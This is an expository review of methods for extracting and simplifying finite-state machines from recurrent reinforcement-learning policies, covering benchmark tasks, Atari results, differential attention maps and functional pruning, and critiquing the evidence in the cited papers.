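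Merging also lets a machine handle inputs outside its sample, so it isn't a mistake in itself, but each merge needs a justification. Merrill and Tsilivis merge two states only if they agree on whether to accept the string so far and the network's memory vectors for them point in nearly the same direction. Koul and colleagues' procedure works only with symbols, so it can merge two very different memory codes as long as their rows do not conflict. A similarity requirement would block some of these merges but produce a larger machine. Some arbitrary choices would remain, since Merrill and Tsilivis note that their result can depend on the order of merging, though they expect little effect in practice.

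Danesh and colleagues found that the merged states are also hard to interpret. They examined four frames that the minimized Ms. Pac-Man machine receives in a single state. One is from early in the game, when most of the rewards remain. Two are from the middle, one with no ghost threatening the player and one with a ghost very close. The last is from near the end, when few rewards remain. A person would not group these situations, and the machine groups them only because the table contained no conflict between the codes.

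Minimization can also add apparent decisions. It increased the number of decision points in six of the 14 Atari machines that Danesh and colleagues minimized, including two Boxing machines, where the number rose from 0 to 19 and from 0 to 14. When states with different recorded observations merge, their single arrows become several arrows leaving one state, which looks like a choice based on the screen. Danesh and colleagues therefore use the unminimized machine, in which each state is a single memory code, and simplify only the drawing.

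## Tests where the right machine is known

Koul and colleagues started with two families of small tasks whose smallest correct machine can be worked out on paper and compared with the extracted one. Atari games don't allow this comparison, because nobody knows in advance what an agent should remember. They designed the first family, the Mode Counter environments, to require different kinds of memory. The second, the Tomita grammars, is a standard benchmark for learning finite-state machines.

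### The Mode Counter environments

A Mode Counter environment is a POMDP whose true state consists of the current mode m and the number c of steps since that mode began. The tests use four modes and four actions, and the agent should always take the action that matches the current mode.

Each mode has a fixed life span Δ(m). When the count reaches Δ(m) − 1, the environment draws the next mode from a distribution that depends on the current one, and the count resets to 0.

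At each step the agent sees only a number between 0 and 1. If the current count c is in a set C, the environment draws this number from the quarter of the range that belongs to the current mode, so 0.61 would mean mode 3. Otherwise it draws from the whole range, and the number is unrelated to the mode. The agent can't tell from the number which case applies.

Koul and colleagues used three versions:

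- In Amnesia, every life span is 1 and every observation reveals the mode. The agent needs no memory, so a reactive policy is optimal.
- In Blind, C is empty, so the observations are pure noise. The modes follow a fixed order and can last several steps. Only an agent that counts can get the actions right, and the optimal policy is open-loop.
- Tracker is like Amnesia, but modes can last longer than one step, and only the first observation in each mode is informative. The agent has to remember the mode and count the steps until the next informative observation.

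Tracker needs a separate memory state for every combination of mode and count. Two counts in the same mode share an action, but they differ in how many steps remain before the next informative number, so an agent that confused them would use the wrong observation. The number of states in the correct machine is therefore the sum of the life spans. That number is 10, so life spans of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would fit. In four of the 10 states, the last of each mode, the next observation determines the next mode. The other six each lead to one next state whatever the agent sees.

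The correct machine for Blind also has 10 states, but they form a fixed cycle with no decision points. Amnesia needs only four states, one per action.

### The extracted Mode Counter machines

Each network had a layer of four units that computed the observation features and a GRU with eight units that held the memory. Koul and colleagues trained each network to imitate the optimal policy until it matched every action in the training data. They then inserted QBNs with four or eight units for the memory and four or eight for the features. This gave 12 combinations across the three versions, and they tested each one over 50 episodes.

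Four of the 12 networks scored 100% immediately after the quantized bottlenecks were inserted, and seven scored 98% or 99%. The last scored 78% in Blind, where no later observation can correct a lost count. After fine-tuning, every network scored 100% except one in Tracker.

| Version | States before merging | States after merging | Observation symbols before | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
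| Amnesia | 6–7 | 4 | 5–7 | 4 |
| Blind | 12–15 | 10 | 6–8 | 1 |
| Tracker | 23–91 | 10 (50 in one case) | 5 | 4 |

In 11 of the 12 cases, the minimized machine was exactly the correct one. In the Blind networks, the features still took six to eight different codes in response to the noise, but the codes had no effect on the actions that followed. Merging reduced them to a single symbol, so someone who knew nothing about the environment could see that the policy ignores its observations.

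For one Blind network, with eight memory units and four feature units, the published table lists 5 states before minimization and 10 after. This can't be right, because minimization never adds states and a machine with 5 states can't count through a cycle of 10. The copy of the results on Ecosyste.ms lists 15 states before minimization, so the 5 is almost certainly a misprint.

The only real failure was the Tracker network with four units in each QBN, where the errors of the two QBNs added up. Minimization only reduced its 58 memory codes to 50 states. The machine still scored 98%. This seems to be the share of correct steps, because some other networks averaged 99%, which is impossible over 50 episodes that each score 0 or 1.

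A small error rate can produce so many extra states because minimization preserves mistakes along with correct behaviour. If one code occasionally leads to a wrong action, it can't be merged with codes that never do. The codes that lead to it can then end in the same wrong action, so they may also have to stay separate, and so on backwards through the machine. Someone who didn't know the correct machine might conclude from this one that Tracker needs 50 memory states.

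### The Tomita grammars

The Tomita grammars are seven rules for accepting or rejecting strings of 0s and 1s. Each rule can be written as a finite automaton with a few states. Koul and colleagues turned each grammar into an environment with two actions, "accept" and "reject", and a reward for the correct action on the last symbol.

The networks had a GRU with 10 units and again learned by imitation. The training strings were 1 to 50 symbols long, and half were acceptable. Including unacceptable strings matters. Adriaensen and Maene (2024) extracted automata from transformers and found that models trained only on acceptable strings did not learn "garbage" states, which are reached by strings that no further symbols can make acceptable.

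Koul and colleagues inserted only a memory QBN, with either eight or 16 units. They tested every network on 100 strings.

| Grammar | Acceptable strings | States in correct machine | Extracted, 8 units | Extracted, 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1s | 2 | 2 (100%) | 2 (100%) |
| 2 | 10 repeated | 3 | 3 (100%) | 3 (100%) |
| 3 | no odd run of 0s after an odd run of 1s | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |
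| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 5 | even number of 0s and even number of 1s | 4 | 115 (96%) | 4 (100%) |
| 6 | numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 12 (98%) | 11 (99%) |
| 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any run may be empty) | 5 | 5 (100%) | 5 (100%) |

The paper's text names grammar 6 as the only exception, but its table also shows the failure on grammar 5 with eight units. The original network for grammar 6 already made a mistake on the test strings, so part of the excess may accurately reflect an imperfect network. The network for grammar 5 made no mistakes until the QBN was inserted. The QBN's eight three-valued units allow 6,561 codes, far more than the four states required. It had enough codes, so it must have assigned the same code to some memory vectors that needed different treatment.

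Grammars 5 and 6 are also hard for other extraction methods. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the average number of symbols one must change to make an acceptable string unacceptable, or the reverse. For grammars 5 and 6 the average is one, the smallest possible, and changing any symbol of an acceptable string makes it unacceptable. Wang and colleagues then extracted automata by clustering the memory vectors of five types of recurrent network. Most types did worse as the grammars became more complex by this measure, and several failed on 5 and 6.

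In grammars 5 and 6, a miscount also lasts until the end of the string. In grammar 4, a 1 resets the count of consecutive 0s, so a miscount usually disappears at the next 1. For grammar 5, about one miscount every few hundred symbols would lower the accuracy to 96%.

Merrill and Tsilivis, however, recovered faithful automata for all seven grammars by merging states. Their networks had 100 memory units and were trained on labels showing whether each successive prefix of a string was acceptable. They also found that extraction became easier if training continued after the network reached perfect accuracy, because the extra training compressed its memory into fewer distinct states.

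### Why these tests are easier than Atari

Across both families, Koul and colleagues extracted 26 machines. Of these, 22 were exactly right, including every machine that scored 100%. This is good evidence that the whole procedure, from recording to minimization, works and can tell reactive, open-loop and mixed policies apart.

However, a network that misclassifies one string in 50 would still get a perfect score on 100 strings about 13% of the time. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses a method that searches for strings on which the network and a candidate automaton disagree. It quickly found misclassified strings for some networks that had seemed perfect.

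The transition tables in these tests are also much easier to fill than those for Atari. The largest Tomita table had 518 states and two inputs, or 1,036 cells, and random strings can reach most of the cells that matter. The largest Tracker table had 455 cells. The Pong table was almost entirely empty. These tests therefore show that minimization works when the table is nearly complete, but they hardly test whether it fills in empty cells correctly.

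Each task also has a small correct machine by design, and imitation gave the networks a correct action to copy. Reinforcement learning provides no correct action to copy. El Asri (2019), in *A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs*, found that recurrent networks trained by policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities according to the reward, often fail to reach an optimal policy when different states call for the same action. Blind and Tracker both have such states, since an agent must distinguish the second step of a mode from the third while acting the same way in both.

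### Whether reward teaches the true state

In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether agents that learn only from reward come to track the true state of a known automaton. In each episode, an automaton reads a string of symbols. At every step there is a 50% chance that the agent chooses the symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols but not the automaton's state. Its only reward is 1, given at the end if the automaton finishes in an accepting state.

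Since the automaton is known, Allchin could compute the best possible success rate by working backwards from the last step. In the parity task, for example, the agent wins if the string contains an even number of 1s. An agent that knows the current parity can always win if it controls the last symbol, and wins half the time if it doesn't. It controls the last symbol half the time, so the best possible rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. Random play wins 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the best rate.

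Allchin also trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the automaton's true state from the network's internal features. Separately, a GRU trained to predict the correct state did so perfectly, even on strings four times longer than those in training. So if an agent with the same architecture didn't track the state, the cause was its training and not the size of the network.

The training algorithm made a large difference. With A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm that Koul and colleagues used on Atari, agents on parity scored 0.66 of the best rate, no better than random play, and the probe did barely better than guessing. Five times as much training didn't help on parity, but on a task that requires tracking a binary number's remainder after division by 3, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe improved too. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger algorithm, scored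 about 0.8 on parity, though the probe still recovered less than half of what was possible.

Allchin suggests that parity may be hard to learn because the reward contains little information about early choices. If the agent chooses a symbol and the environment later adds one at random, the final parity is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent chose. An early choice affects the outcome only if the agent controls every later step. For a choice 10 steps from the end, this happens once in 1,024 episodes. An agent that reacts to the later symbols can avoid this problem, but it must first learn to react. Allchin does not claim that this makes learning impossible.

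The same property appears in any automaton where no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Allchin calls these permutation automata. Their states never merge, so later input never erases the information held in the state. Tomita grammars 5 and 6 are permutation automata, and the other five are not. The bottleneck failures on those two grammars have a different cause from failures to learn from reward, but this property makes the task harder in both cases.

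Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 new random automata. In 86 of the 103 permutation automata and 20 of the other 50, the probe recovered less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata, so the overall failure rate is weak evidence about tasks in general.

Agents rarely scored well without encoding the state. Only two of the 106 agents that failed the probe test scored at least 0.85 of the best rate. However, on a task where the string must end in 1000, the agent scored only 0.41 even though the probe could read the state well.

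A probe detects any information about the state in the features, even if the policy never uses it, whereas minimizing the extracted machine discards distinctions that make no difference to the recorded actions. Allchin edited the features of agents on a similar task to represent a different state. The agents' preferred action changed as predicted in between 4% and 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% for edits in a random direction. Some of these agents therefore seem to have encoded the state without acting on it.

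Allchin's results mean that a machine extracted from a reward-trained agent may differ from the task's true automaton even if the extraction is perfect. We can't infer from them how often this happens in Atari, where rewards can arrive throughout an episode and each frame shows much of the game's state. More informative observations helped in Allchin's experiments. In a task that required tracking a remainder after division by 5, agents scored 0.50 of the best rate when the observations revealed nothing about the state beyond the symbols. Adding a signal that identified the state at an average of one step in 10, and was random at the others, raised the score to 0.90.

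## What the minimized machines show for six Atari games

Koul and colleagues had no correct machines for the Atari games to compare with the extracted ones, so they could only check the scores and inspect the machines. For the 2018 experiment they trained one network each for Pong, Freeway, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders, using the convolutional layers, 32-unit GRU and deterministic four-frame games described earlier. The training algorithm, A3C, is an actor-critic method, so the network learns to predict future reward as well as to choose actions.

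Koul and colleagues inserted QBNs of four sizes into each network, with 64 or 128 units for the memory and 100 or 400 for the features. This gave 24 machines from only six networks. The ranges in the table cover the four sizes.

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States, before and after merging | Observation symbols, before and after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
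| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383, then 3–4 | 371–374, then 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49, then 24–33 | 1, then 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621, then 13–14 | 1,167–2,605, then 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898, then 8–11 | 1,514–1,874, then 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931, then 6–12 | 1,457–1,921, then 27–35 |

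A Moore machine needs at least one state for each action it uses, so the choice of action set affects the machine's size. Koul and colleagues reduced the action set to three actions for Pong and four for Space Invaders, partly to make the machines easier to read.

### Freeway

In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The quantized network had one memory code and one observation code before any merging. Its machine has a single state with the action "up" and a single transition back to that state.

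This strategy was already known. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the platform most Atari research uses, included a baseline that holds one joystick action for the whole game. The best such action scored 21.0 in Freeway, while the paper's five learning agents scored between 11.3 and 19.1. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that a list of the network's actions would also have revealed the strategy, but they were encouraged that the extraction revealed it.

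DQN scored 30.3 in Freeway, so a policy that reacts to the cars can do much better. Koul and colleagues' table also lists A3C with a recurrent network, which scored only 0.1. The A3C results come from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which started its test games from positions in human play. With these starts, DQN scored 25.8 in both Freeway and Boxing, while Koul and colleagues' table gives it 30.3 and 71.8, so the comparison columns mix test protocols. The agents in those columns also had to handle varied starts, while Koul and colleagues' networks began from the same start every time. The networks' scores of 100 in Boxing and 60 in Bowling therefore don't show that they were better players than DQN.

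### Bowling

The Bowling machine also has one observation symbol, but 24 or 33 states, depending on the size of the memory QBN. It goes through an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop until the game ends. At four frames per action and 60 frames per second, the 24-state machine must start repeating itself within 1.6 seconds of play.

The open-loop routine in Bowling performs better than it sounds. Holding one action scores at most 30, according to *The Arcade Learning Environment*, and DQN scored 42.4. Koul and colleagues note that the open-loop structure is not obvious from watching the agent play.

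Since the game is deterministic, the existence of an open-loop machine with this score proves little by itself. The way the machine was extracted is stronger evidence. The features QBN gave every frame the same code, so its decoder passed the same 100 numbers to the GRU at every step. The score stayed at 60 without fine-tuning, so the GRU and the action layer still had their original weights. In effect, the original network scored just as well without seeing the screen, because its own memory updates produced the sequence of actions.

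The transition table also has none of the missing entries that make other machines ambiguous. There is only one observation symbol, so the table has one column, and every state in the loop has an entry in it. Minimization therefore has only one possible result, and it can't introduce a false dependence on observations or remove a real one.

This machine may not reproduce every move of the original network. If the machines built with the two sizes of memory QBN had taken the same actions throughout the game, minimization should have reduced them to the same number of states. It reduced one to 33 states and the other to 24, so they almost certainly played different sequences that both scored 60, and at most one can match the original move for move. The experiment therefore shows that the network did not need the screen for its score, but the screen may still have affected some of its moves.

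The constant observation code shows that the Bowling network ignores its input. The loop in its memory would not be enough to show this, because a policy that depends heavily on its input can have a similar loop. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent policies on mazes and procedurally generated games, and let the memory carry over between episodes. Once a policy had adapted to a task, its memory settled into a closed loop and returned to that loop after a disturbance. Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the observations. Each reset returns the agent to the same situation, so it sees roughly the same sequence again, and this repetition pulls the memory into a cycle.

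### Pong

Koul and colleagues interpret the smallest Pong machine, which has three states and 10 observation symbols, as a set of rules that map observations directly to actions without needing memory. The machine wins every point, for a score of 21.

The evidence for this reading is much weaker than it is for Bowling. Before merging, the Pong networks had more than 370 observation codes, compared with one for Bowling, and their transition tables were almost empty. As the six-step example showed, merging the states of such a table first can make a policy look reactive.

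Koul and colleagues also did not test whether the network still scores 21 on Pong when the GRU's memory is reset to a fixed vector before every frame. This would be the equivalent of the experiment that the features QBN incidentally provided for Bowling. If the network still scored 21, the policy would be reactive in the ordinary sense. Without that test, the three-state machine shows only that a reactive rule can reproduce one recorded game. Danesh and colleagues later found that Pong can be won without using the observations at all.

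One of the four Pong machines doesn't quite fit the reactive interpretation either. It has four states for three actions, so at least two states share an action. If the program found the smallest machine, those two states must respond differently to some observation, and the next action depends partly on memory. But the program may not have found the smallest machine.

### Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders

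Koul and colleagues concluded from the transitions of the other three machines that these policies use both memory and observations. They did not interpret the individual states or symbols, leaving that to future tools.

Breakout has four actions and its machines have 8 to 11 states, so several states share an action. The minimization program keeps two such states separate when the recorded play contains a conflict between them. Such a conflict means that memory affected what the quantized network did. The same argument applies to Space Invaders, where two of the machines have 12 states for four actions.

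The evidence that the policies use observations is less secure, because merging can create branches that were not in the recorded play, as it did in Danesh and colleagues' Boxing machines. The argument from the number of states doesn't help with Boxing either, because its machines have 13 or 14 states and the game has 18 possible actions. The minimized machine therefore never uses at least four of those actions.

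### The points lost in Breakout and Space Invaders

In four of the games, the quantized networks matched or nearly matched the originals. In Breakout they kept only about half of the original score even after fine-tuning, and in Space Invaders they kept between 57% and 79%. Larger bottlenecks did not reliably improve scores. In Breakout, the two networks with 128 memory units scored 377 and 379, while the two with 64 scored 423 and 415.

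Koul and colleagues traced the losses to rare parts of the games that the QBNs reconstructed badly. In Breakout, for example, the machine failed to press the fire button after the first board.

Several features of the method make this kind of failure likely. Reconstruction error is an average over all recorded vectors, so even large errors in a situation that accounts for one vector in 5,000 barely change it. The recordings also contain few late situations, because a policy that moves at random 30% of the time is unlikely to keep the ball in play until the wall is gone. The instructions for the published code, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, set the "maximum number of steps" for generating this data to 100 in most experiments. If that number limits how long the policy plays before the random moves begin, they would begin well before the end of the first board in nearly all the recordings. Fine-tuning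 also uses recorded play, so it can only fix errors in situations that the recordings contain.

The scores don't entirely fit this account. Clearing the first wall in Atari Breakout is worth 432 points, and all four quantized networks scored slightly less than that. If these are the scores of single games, a few bricks were still standing when play stopped. The player also has to press fire to launch a new ball after losing one, so the network may have stalled at that point instead. In either case, the network scored about 350 points lower because one action was missing at a critical moment.

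The loss in Space Invaders probably comes from how these QBNs were trained rather than from the policy needing continuous memory. Danesh and colleagues later extracted Space Invaders machines that scored 1,820, the same as Koul and colleagues' original network, using QBNs with as few as 32 units for the memory and 50 for the features. Their Breakout machines scored 404, still below the score for clearing a wall.

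### What one network per game can support

The four machines for each game come from the same trained network, so their agreement shows that the extraction is fairly stable across bottleneck sizes, but not that another network trained on the same game would use its memory in the same way.

Networks trained with identical settings can differ a great deal. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games, with 10 random seeds for each combination, and played 100 games with each trained network. In one set of Space Invaders networks, the combined scores formed two separate clusters. In a set of Breakout networks, the scores averaged 209 and covered almost the whole range possible on the first wall.

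Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 networks per game on five Atari games with sticky actions. They put the scores on a common percentage scale and averaged the results over the games. At the end of training, DQN networks scored 8% at the 5th percentile and 32% at the 95th. Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, scored much higher overall but had nearly as wide a spread, from 61% to 82%.

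These studies measured scores and did not extract machines. But if two networks always take their top action in a deterministic game and get different scores, their policies must differ. Similar scores don't guarantee similar policies, as the two Bowling machines of different sizes suggest.

Danesh and colleagues later extracted two Bowling machines that scored 60, the same as Koul and colleagues' machines, but theirs had 525 and 552 observation symbols instead of one, and five decision points each. The matching score suggests that both groups may have started from the same network, but Danesh and colleagues describe a last convolutional layer with twice as many filters. If the network was the same, the number of observation symbols depends heavily on how the QBN happened to train, and a large number doesn't mean that the policy needs the screen. If the networks were different, two Bowling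 policies with equal scores can treat their input quite differently. When Danesh and colleagues trained a Bowling network with another algorithm, R2D2, the machines scored only 18 and 19, less than the score from holding down one joystick action.

The 2018 results are therefore best read as examples of what training can produce. A3C produced a Bowling policy that scores 60 without using the screen and a Freeway policy that only moves up. Finding out how often it does so would require many networks per game. Koul and colleagues published their trained networks, so the extraction is easy to repeat with new QBNs, but repeating it on the same six networks would not show how often A3C produces such policies.

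## Which branches matter: cutting them out of Atari machines

Koul and colleagues drew their conclusions about Atari from minimized machines. In a 2021 paper, Danesh and colleagues, including Koul and Fern, instead cut branches out of the unminimized machine one at a time and checked whether the score fell. In all seven Atari games they tried, they could reduce every decision point to a single branch without lowering the score.

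They object to minimization because it merges states that mean different things to a person, as with the four unrelated Ms. Pac-Man frames described earlier. An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020), compares a minimal machine to the shortest possible program for a task, which is usually hard for others to read. They also found that every state was a decision point in all but one of their minimized machines, so the structure of those machines doesn't show which branches are worth looking at.

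### Simplifying the drawing

The unminimized machines are large. One Pong machine has 384 states, and one Seaquest machine has 2,244. But most of these states have only one recorded successor, so they involve no choice. Danesh and colleagues use four reductions to hide them:

- A run of states with a single way forward becomes one dotted arrow, labelled with the number of steps. The machine plays the same series of actions whenever it enters such a run.
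- Some runs contain a loop that the machine goes around only once per visit. The drawing unrolls the loop into a straight line, which the first reduction can then shorten.
- Several arrows between the same two states, each with a different observation symbol, become one arrow labelled with the number of symbols.
- Some games open or close with a period in which the player's actions have no effect. A person marks where the meaningful part of the episode begins and ends, and the drawing replaces the rest with a double line.

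What remains is mostly decision points. In one Ms. Pac-Man machine, the last reduction cut the number of decision points from 34 to 19. The 15 apparent decisions it removed came during the start-up or the ending, when nothing the agent did could change the game.

These reductions don't change what the machine does and, unlike minimization, require no guesses about empty cells in the transition table. Unrolling does involve some interpretation. A state where a loop begins has two exits, one into the loop and one past it. The unrolled drawing shows that state twice with one exit each time, which treats the second exit as a matter of timing rather than a response to the screen.

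### Finding the pixels that separate two branches

At a decision point, the next state depends on the observation, but the machine doesn't show which part of the frame makes the difference. Danesh and colleagues built a tool to find it, called differential attention (differential saliency in the earlier version of the paper). It takes two frames that sent the machine down different branches from the same state and highlights the pixels responsible.

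The tool adapts integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that divides a network's output among its inputs. The method needs a baseline, which is a reference input to compare against. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a network output F, the share of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Pixel i's share is the output's average sensitivity to that pixel as the image gradually changes from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the amount the pixel changed. The shares of all the pixels add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

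A network with two pixels, p and q, and output F = p × q is enough to check this. Let the baseline be p = 0, q = 0.5 and the input be p = 1, q = 1, so the output rises from 0 to 1. The sensitivity to p is q, which averages 0.75 during the fade, and p changes by 1, so its share is 0.75. The sensitivity to q is p, which averages 0.5, and q changes by 0.5, so its share is 0.25. The two shares add up to 1, which equals the change in the output.

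For images the baseline is often a black picture, on which the network's output is close to zero. Danesh and colleagues use the rival frame instead, so the shares explain why the network treated one frame differently from the other. The procedure is:

1. Compute the observation code for each frame and list the units whose rounded values differ.
2. For each of these units, take its value just before rounding as F. Compute the integrated gradients of the first frame with the second frame as the baseline.
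3. Average the sizes of the resulting maps, ignoring their signs, to get one picture.

The pixel values in each separate map sum to how much its code unit changes between the two frames. The values in the final picture no longer have this meaning because their signs have been removed.

The rounding is a bigger problem for interpretation. If a unit has the value 0.51 for one frame and 0.49 for the other, these round to 1 and 0, so the frames get different codes even though the pixels changed the unit's value by only 0.02. The map correctly shows which pixels pushed the unit over the threshold, but not whether the distinction was useful to the agent. The fade between the two frames also passes through images that never occur in the game, such as one with two half-bright balls.

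### Functional pruning

Danesh and colleagues found that many of these maps made little sense as strategy. Machines branched on frames that looked nearly the same, and what followed the different branches often looked similar too. The researchers suspected that many branches were left over from training. If a network happens to respond to an irrelevant detail and then learns to play well either way, the response doesn't lower its score, so training doesn't push the network to drop it.

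Inspecting the machine can't settle this, so they tested it with an experiment they call functional pruning:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. Working forward from the start state, go to a decision point and remove its least used branch.
3. Play the game with the altered machine. Whenever an observation would have sent it down the missing branch, force it down the most used branch instead.
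4. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, restore the branch. Otherwise leave it out for good.
5. Repeat with the next least used branch, and then with the next decision point.

Unlike minimization, this procedure only has to preserve the machine's score, not its behaviour. The altered machine may take different actions, so its games may unfold differently. Removing a branch also removes any states that the machine could reach only through it.

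If pruning leaves one branch at every decision point, each state has exactly one successor and the machine plays the same sequence of actions whatever is on the screen. Danesh and colleagues then call the original policy a pruned open-loop policy. The original policy may still respond to observations, as long as its score doesn't depend on those responses.

The search is greedy and never reconsiders a removal, so a different order might leave different branches. That doesn't matter here, because one successful set of cuts is enough to show that the removed branches are dispensable, but it would matter if the aim were to find the smallest machine.

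The paper's pseudocode doesn't match this description. It tests only the least used branch at each decision point and removes all the successful candidates together at the end, so a decision point with three branches would keep at least two. Since the reported Pong machine went from three branches to one, the experiments presumably followed the description in the text.

### The Pong machine

The Pong network wins all 21 points by repeating a "kill shot" against the built-in opponent, though it doesn't play the shot in exactly the same way every time. After the reductions, the machine drawn from it has a single decision point, state 197. The machine enters this state once per round, meaning once for each point played, and three different loops lead out of it and back. (The results table counts two decision points for this machine. One of the drawing reductions probably hid the other.)

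Danesh and colleagues looked for what sent the machine into one loop rather than another. They compared a frame that led into the loop through state 275 with one that led to state 352, and found them almost identical. The differential attention map highlighted the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball was in a slightly different place in the two frames because its starting position in the game differs minutely between even and odd rounds. That difference was enough to change the code and send the machine into a different loop. This accounts for two of the three loops, and the paper doesn't explain the third.

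The shift did not seem to require a different way of playing, and pruning confirmed this. Removing every branch except the one through state 275 reduced the machine from 384 states to 271, and it still won 21 points. It now played every round with the same fixed series of moves, including rounds in which it had originally taken other branches.

The Pong machine with 383 states and no decision points, mentioned earlier, gives the same impression. The researchers extracted it with smaller bottlenecks. At four frames per action, 383 steps last about 26 seconds, far too short for 21 rounds, so the machine must have repeated the same states round after round. Presumably its coarser code gave the two starting positions the same symbol. A branch that appears at one bottleneck size but not another is more likely to come from the quantization than from the agent's strategy.

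### Reactive or open-loop

Koul and colleagues concluded from their three-state machine that the Pong policy maps each frame to an action and needs no memory. Danesh and colleagues later reported that Pong needs no observations. The recorded play is compatible with both findings, although they sound like opposite claims about the same kind of network.

In one of the 2018 Pong networks, the record contained 380 memory codes and 374 observation codes. The counts are almost equal, most likely because each memory code nearly always occurs with its own observation code. A given moment in a round brings the same frame and the same memory, so either one is enough to tell how far the round has got and what to do next. "Go up when you see this frame" and "go up at step 40" produce identical moves as long as the frame always arrives at step 40, so an observer can't tell from the moves which rule the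 network follows. The six-step example earlier had the same ambiguity, and there the order of merging decided the answer.

The evidence is better for the open-loop reading than for the reactive one, though. The reactive machine was made by filling empty cells, and it scored 21 in a game it had in effect already recorded. The pruned open-loop machine followed a different loop from the recorded one in some rounds and still won them, which is a real test of whether a fixed sequence is enough, even if the rounds differ only slightly.

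Neither result establishes what the original network responds to. Finding out would require separating the frame from the step, for example by showing the network a frame from step 60 while its memory is at step 40 and seeing which one its action follows. Neither team reports such a test. The action could easily depend on both.

### Results for seven games

Danesh and colleagues trained A3C networks on deterministic versions of seven games. Five of them are in the 2018 set, and Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest replace Freeway. For each game they extracted machines with two pairs of bottleneck sizes: 32 memory units with 50 feature units, and 64 with 100. These are the results for the larger pair:

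| Game | Decision points, before and after pruning | States, before and after pruning | Score, before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5, then 0 | 630, then 546 | 60, then 60 |
| Boxing | 0, then 0 | 1,097, then 1,097 | 100, then 100 |
| Breakout | 5, then 0 | 1,659, then 1,598 | 404, then 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34, then 0 | 895, then 776 | 3,060, then 3,080 |
| Pong | 2, then 0 | 384, then 271 | 21, then 21 |
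| Seaquest | 18, then 0 | 2,244, then 1,834 | 2,580, then 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35, then 0 | 1,914, then 1,832 | 1,820, then 1,820 |

Across the two pairs of sizes, the machines had up to 43 decision points in Ms. Pac-Man and 102 in Space Invaders before pruning. Afterwards, all 14 machines had none. No score fell, and the pruned Ms. Pac-Man machine scored 20 points more, which shows that it was not just replaying the original game.

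The paper's text says Boxing was the only game in which a machine started with no decision points, but the results show that the smaller Pong machine also started with none.

A machine that starts without decision points may still come from a policy that responds to its observations. A state can only be a decision point if the machine visits it at least twice and leaves it in different directions. The Boxing machine has 1,097 states and 1,095 observation symbols, so most of its memory codes probably occurred once in the whole match. A path that never revisits a state has no forks, however strongly each step depends on the frame. Danesh and colleagues describe the Boxing machine as a straight path and take this to mean that the policy relies on memory instead of observations. The record doesn't support that conclusion, because a policy that tracked the opponent's every move would produce the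 same path if the match always unfolded identically.

Ms. Pac-Man is a less extreme case. The machine took most of its branches only once, and no transition occurred more than four times in an episode, which the researchers see as a sign that the network had learned little general strategy. At one decision point, the attention map concentrated on a spot in the middle of the maze that differed depending on whether Pac-Man was there, with less weight on a spot where a ghost might be. The score held up without any of these branches, and the researchers conclude that the highlighted places served only as arbitrary landmarks, though a viewer could easily misread the map as showing the network avoiding ghosts.

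### The same test on a stronger algorithm

Danesh and colleagues repeated the experiment with R2D2, a later algorithm that learns from stored sequences of past play. They replaced its usual memory unit with a GRU to match the A3C networks. The table lists results for the smaller bottlenecks first, then the larger ones.

| Game | Decision points before pruning | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
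| Bowling | 3 and 2 | 19 and 18 |
| Boxing | 0 and 0 | 100 and 100 |
| Breakout | 2 and 3 | 758 and 763 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 21 and 25 | about 10,000 for both |
| Pong | 0 and 0 | 21 and 21 |
| Seaquest | 28 and 19 | about 381,000 and 390,000 |
| Space Invaders | 63 and 42 | about 51,000 and 52,000 |

Pruning again removed every decision point, and no score changed. The paper describes R2D2 as better than A3C in every game, but the two tie in Boxing and Pong, and R2D2 scores far lower in Bowling. It scores far higher in the other four games, so repeating the experiment does extend the finding to much stronger players.

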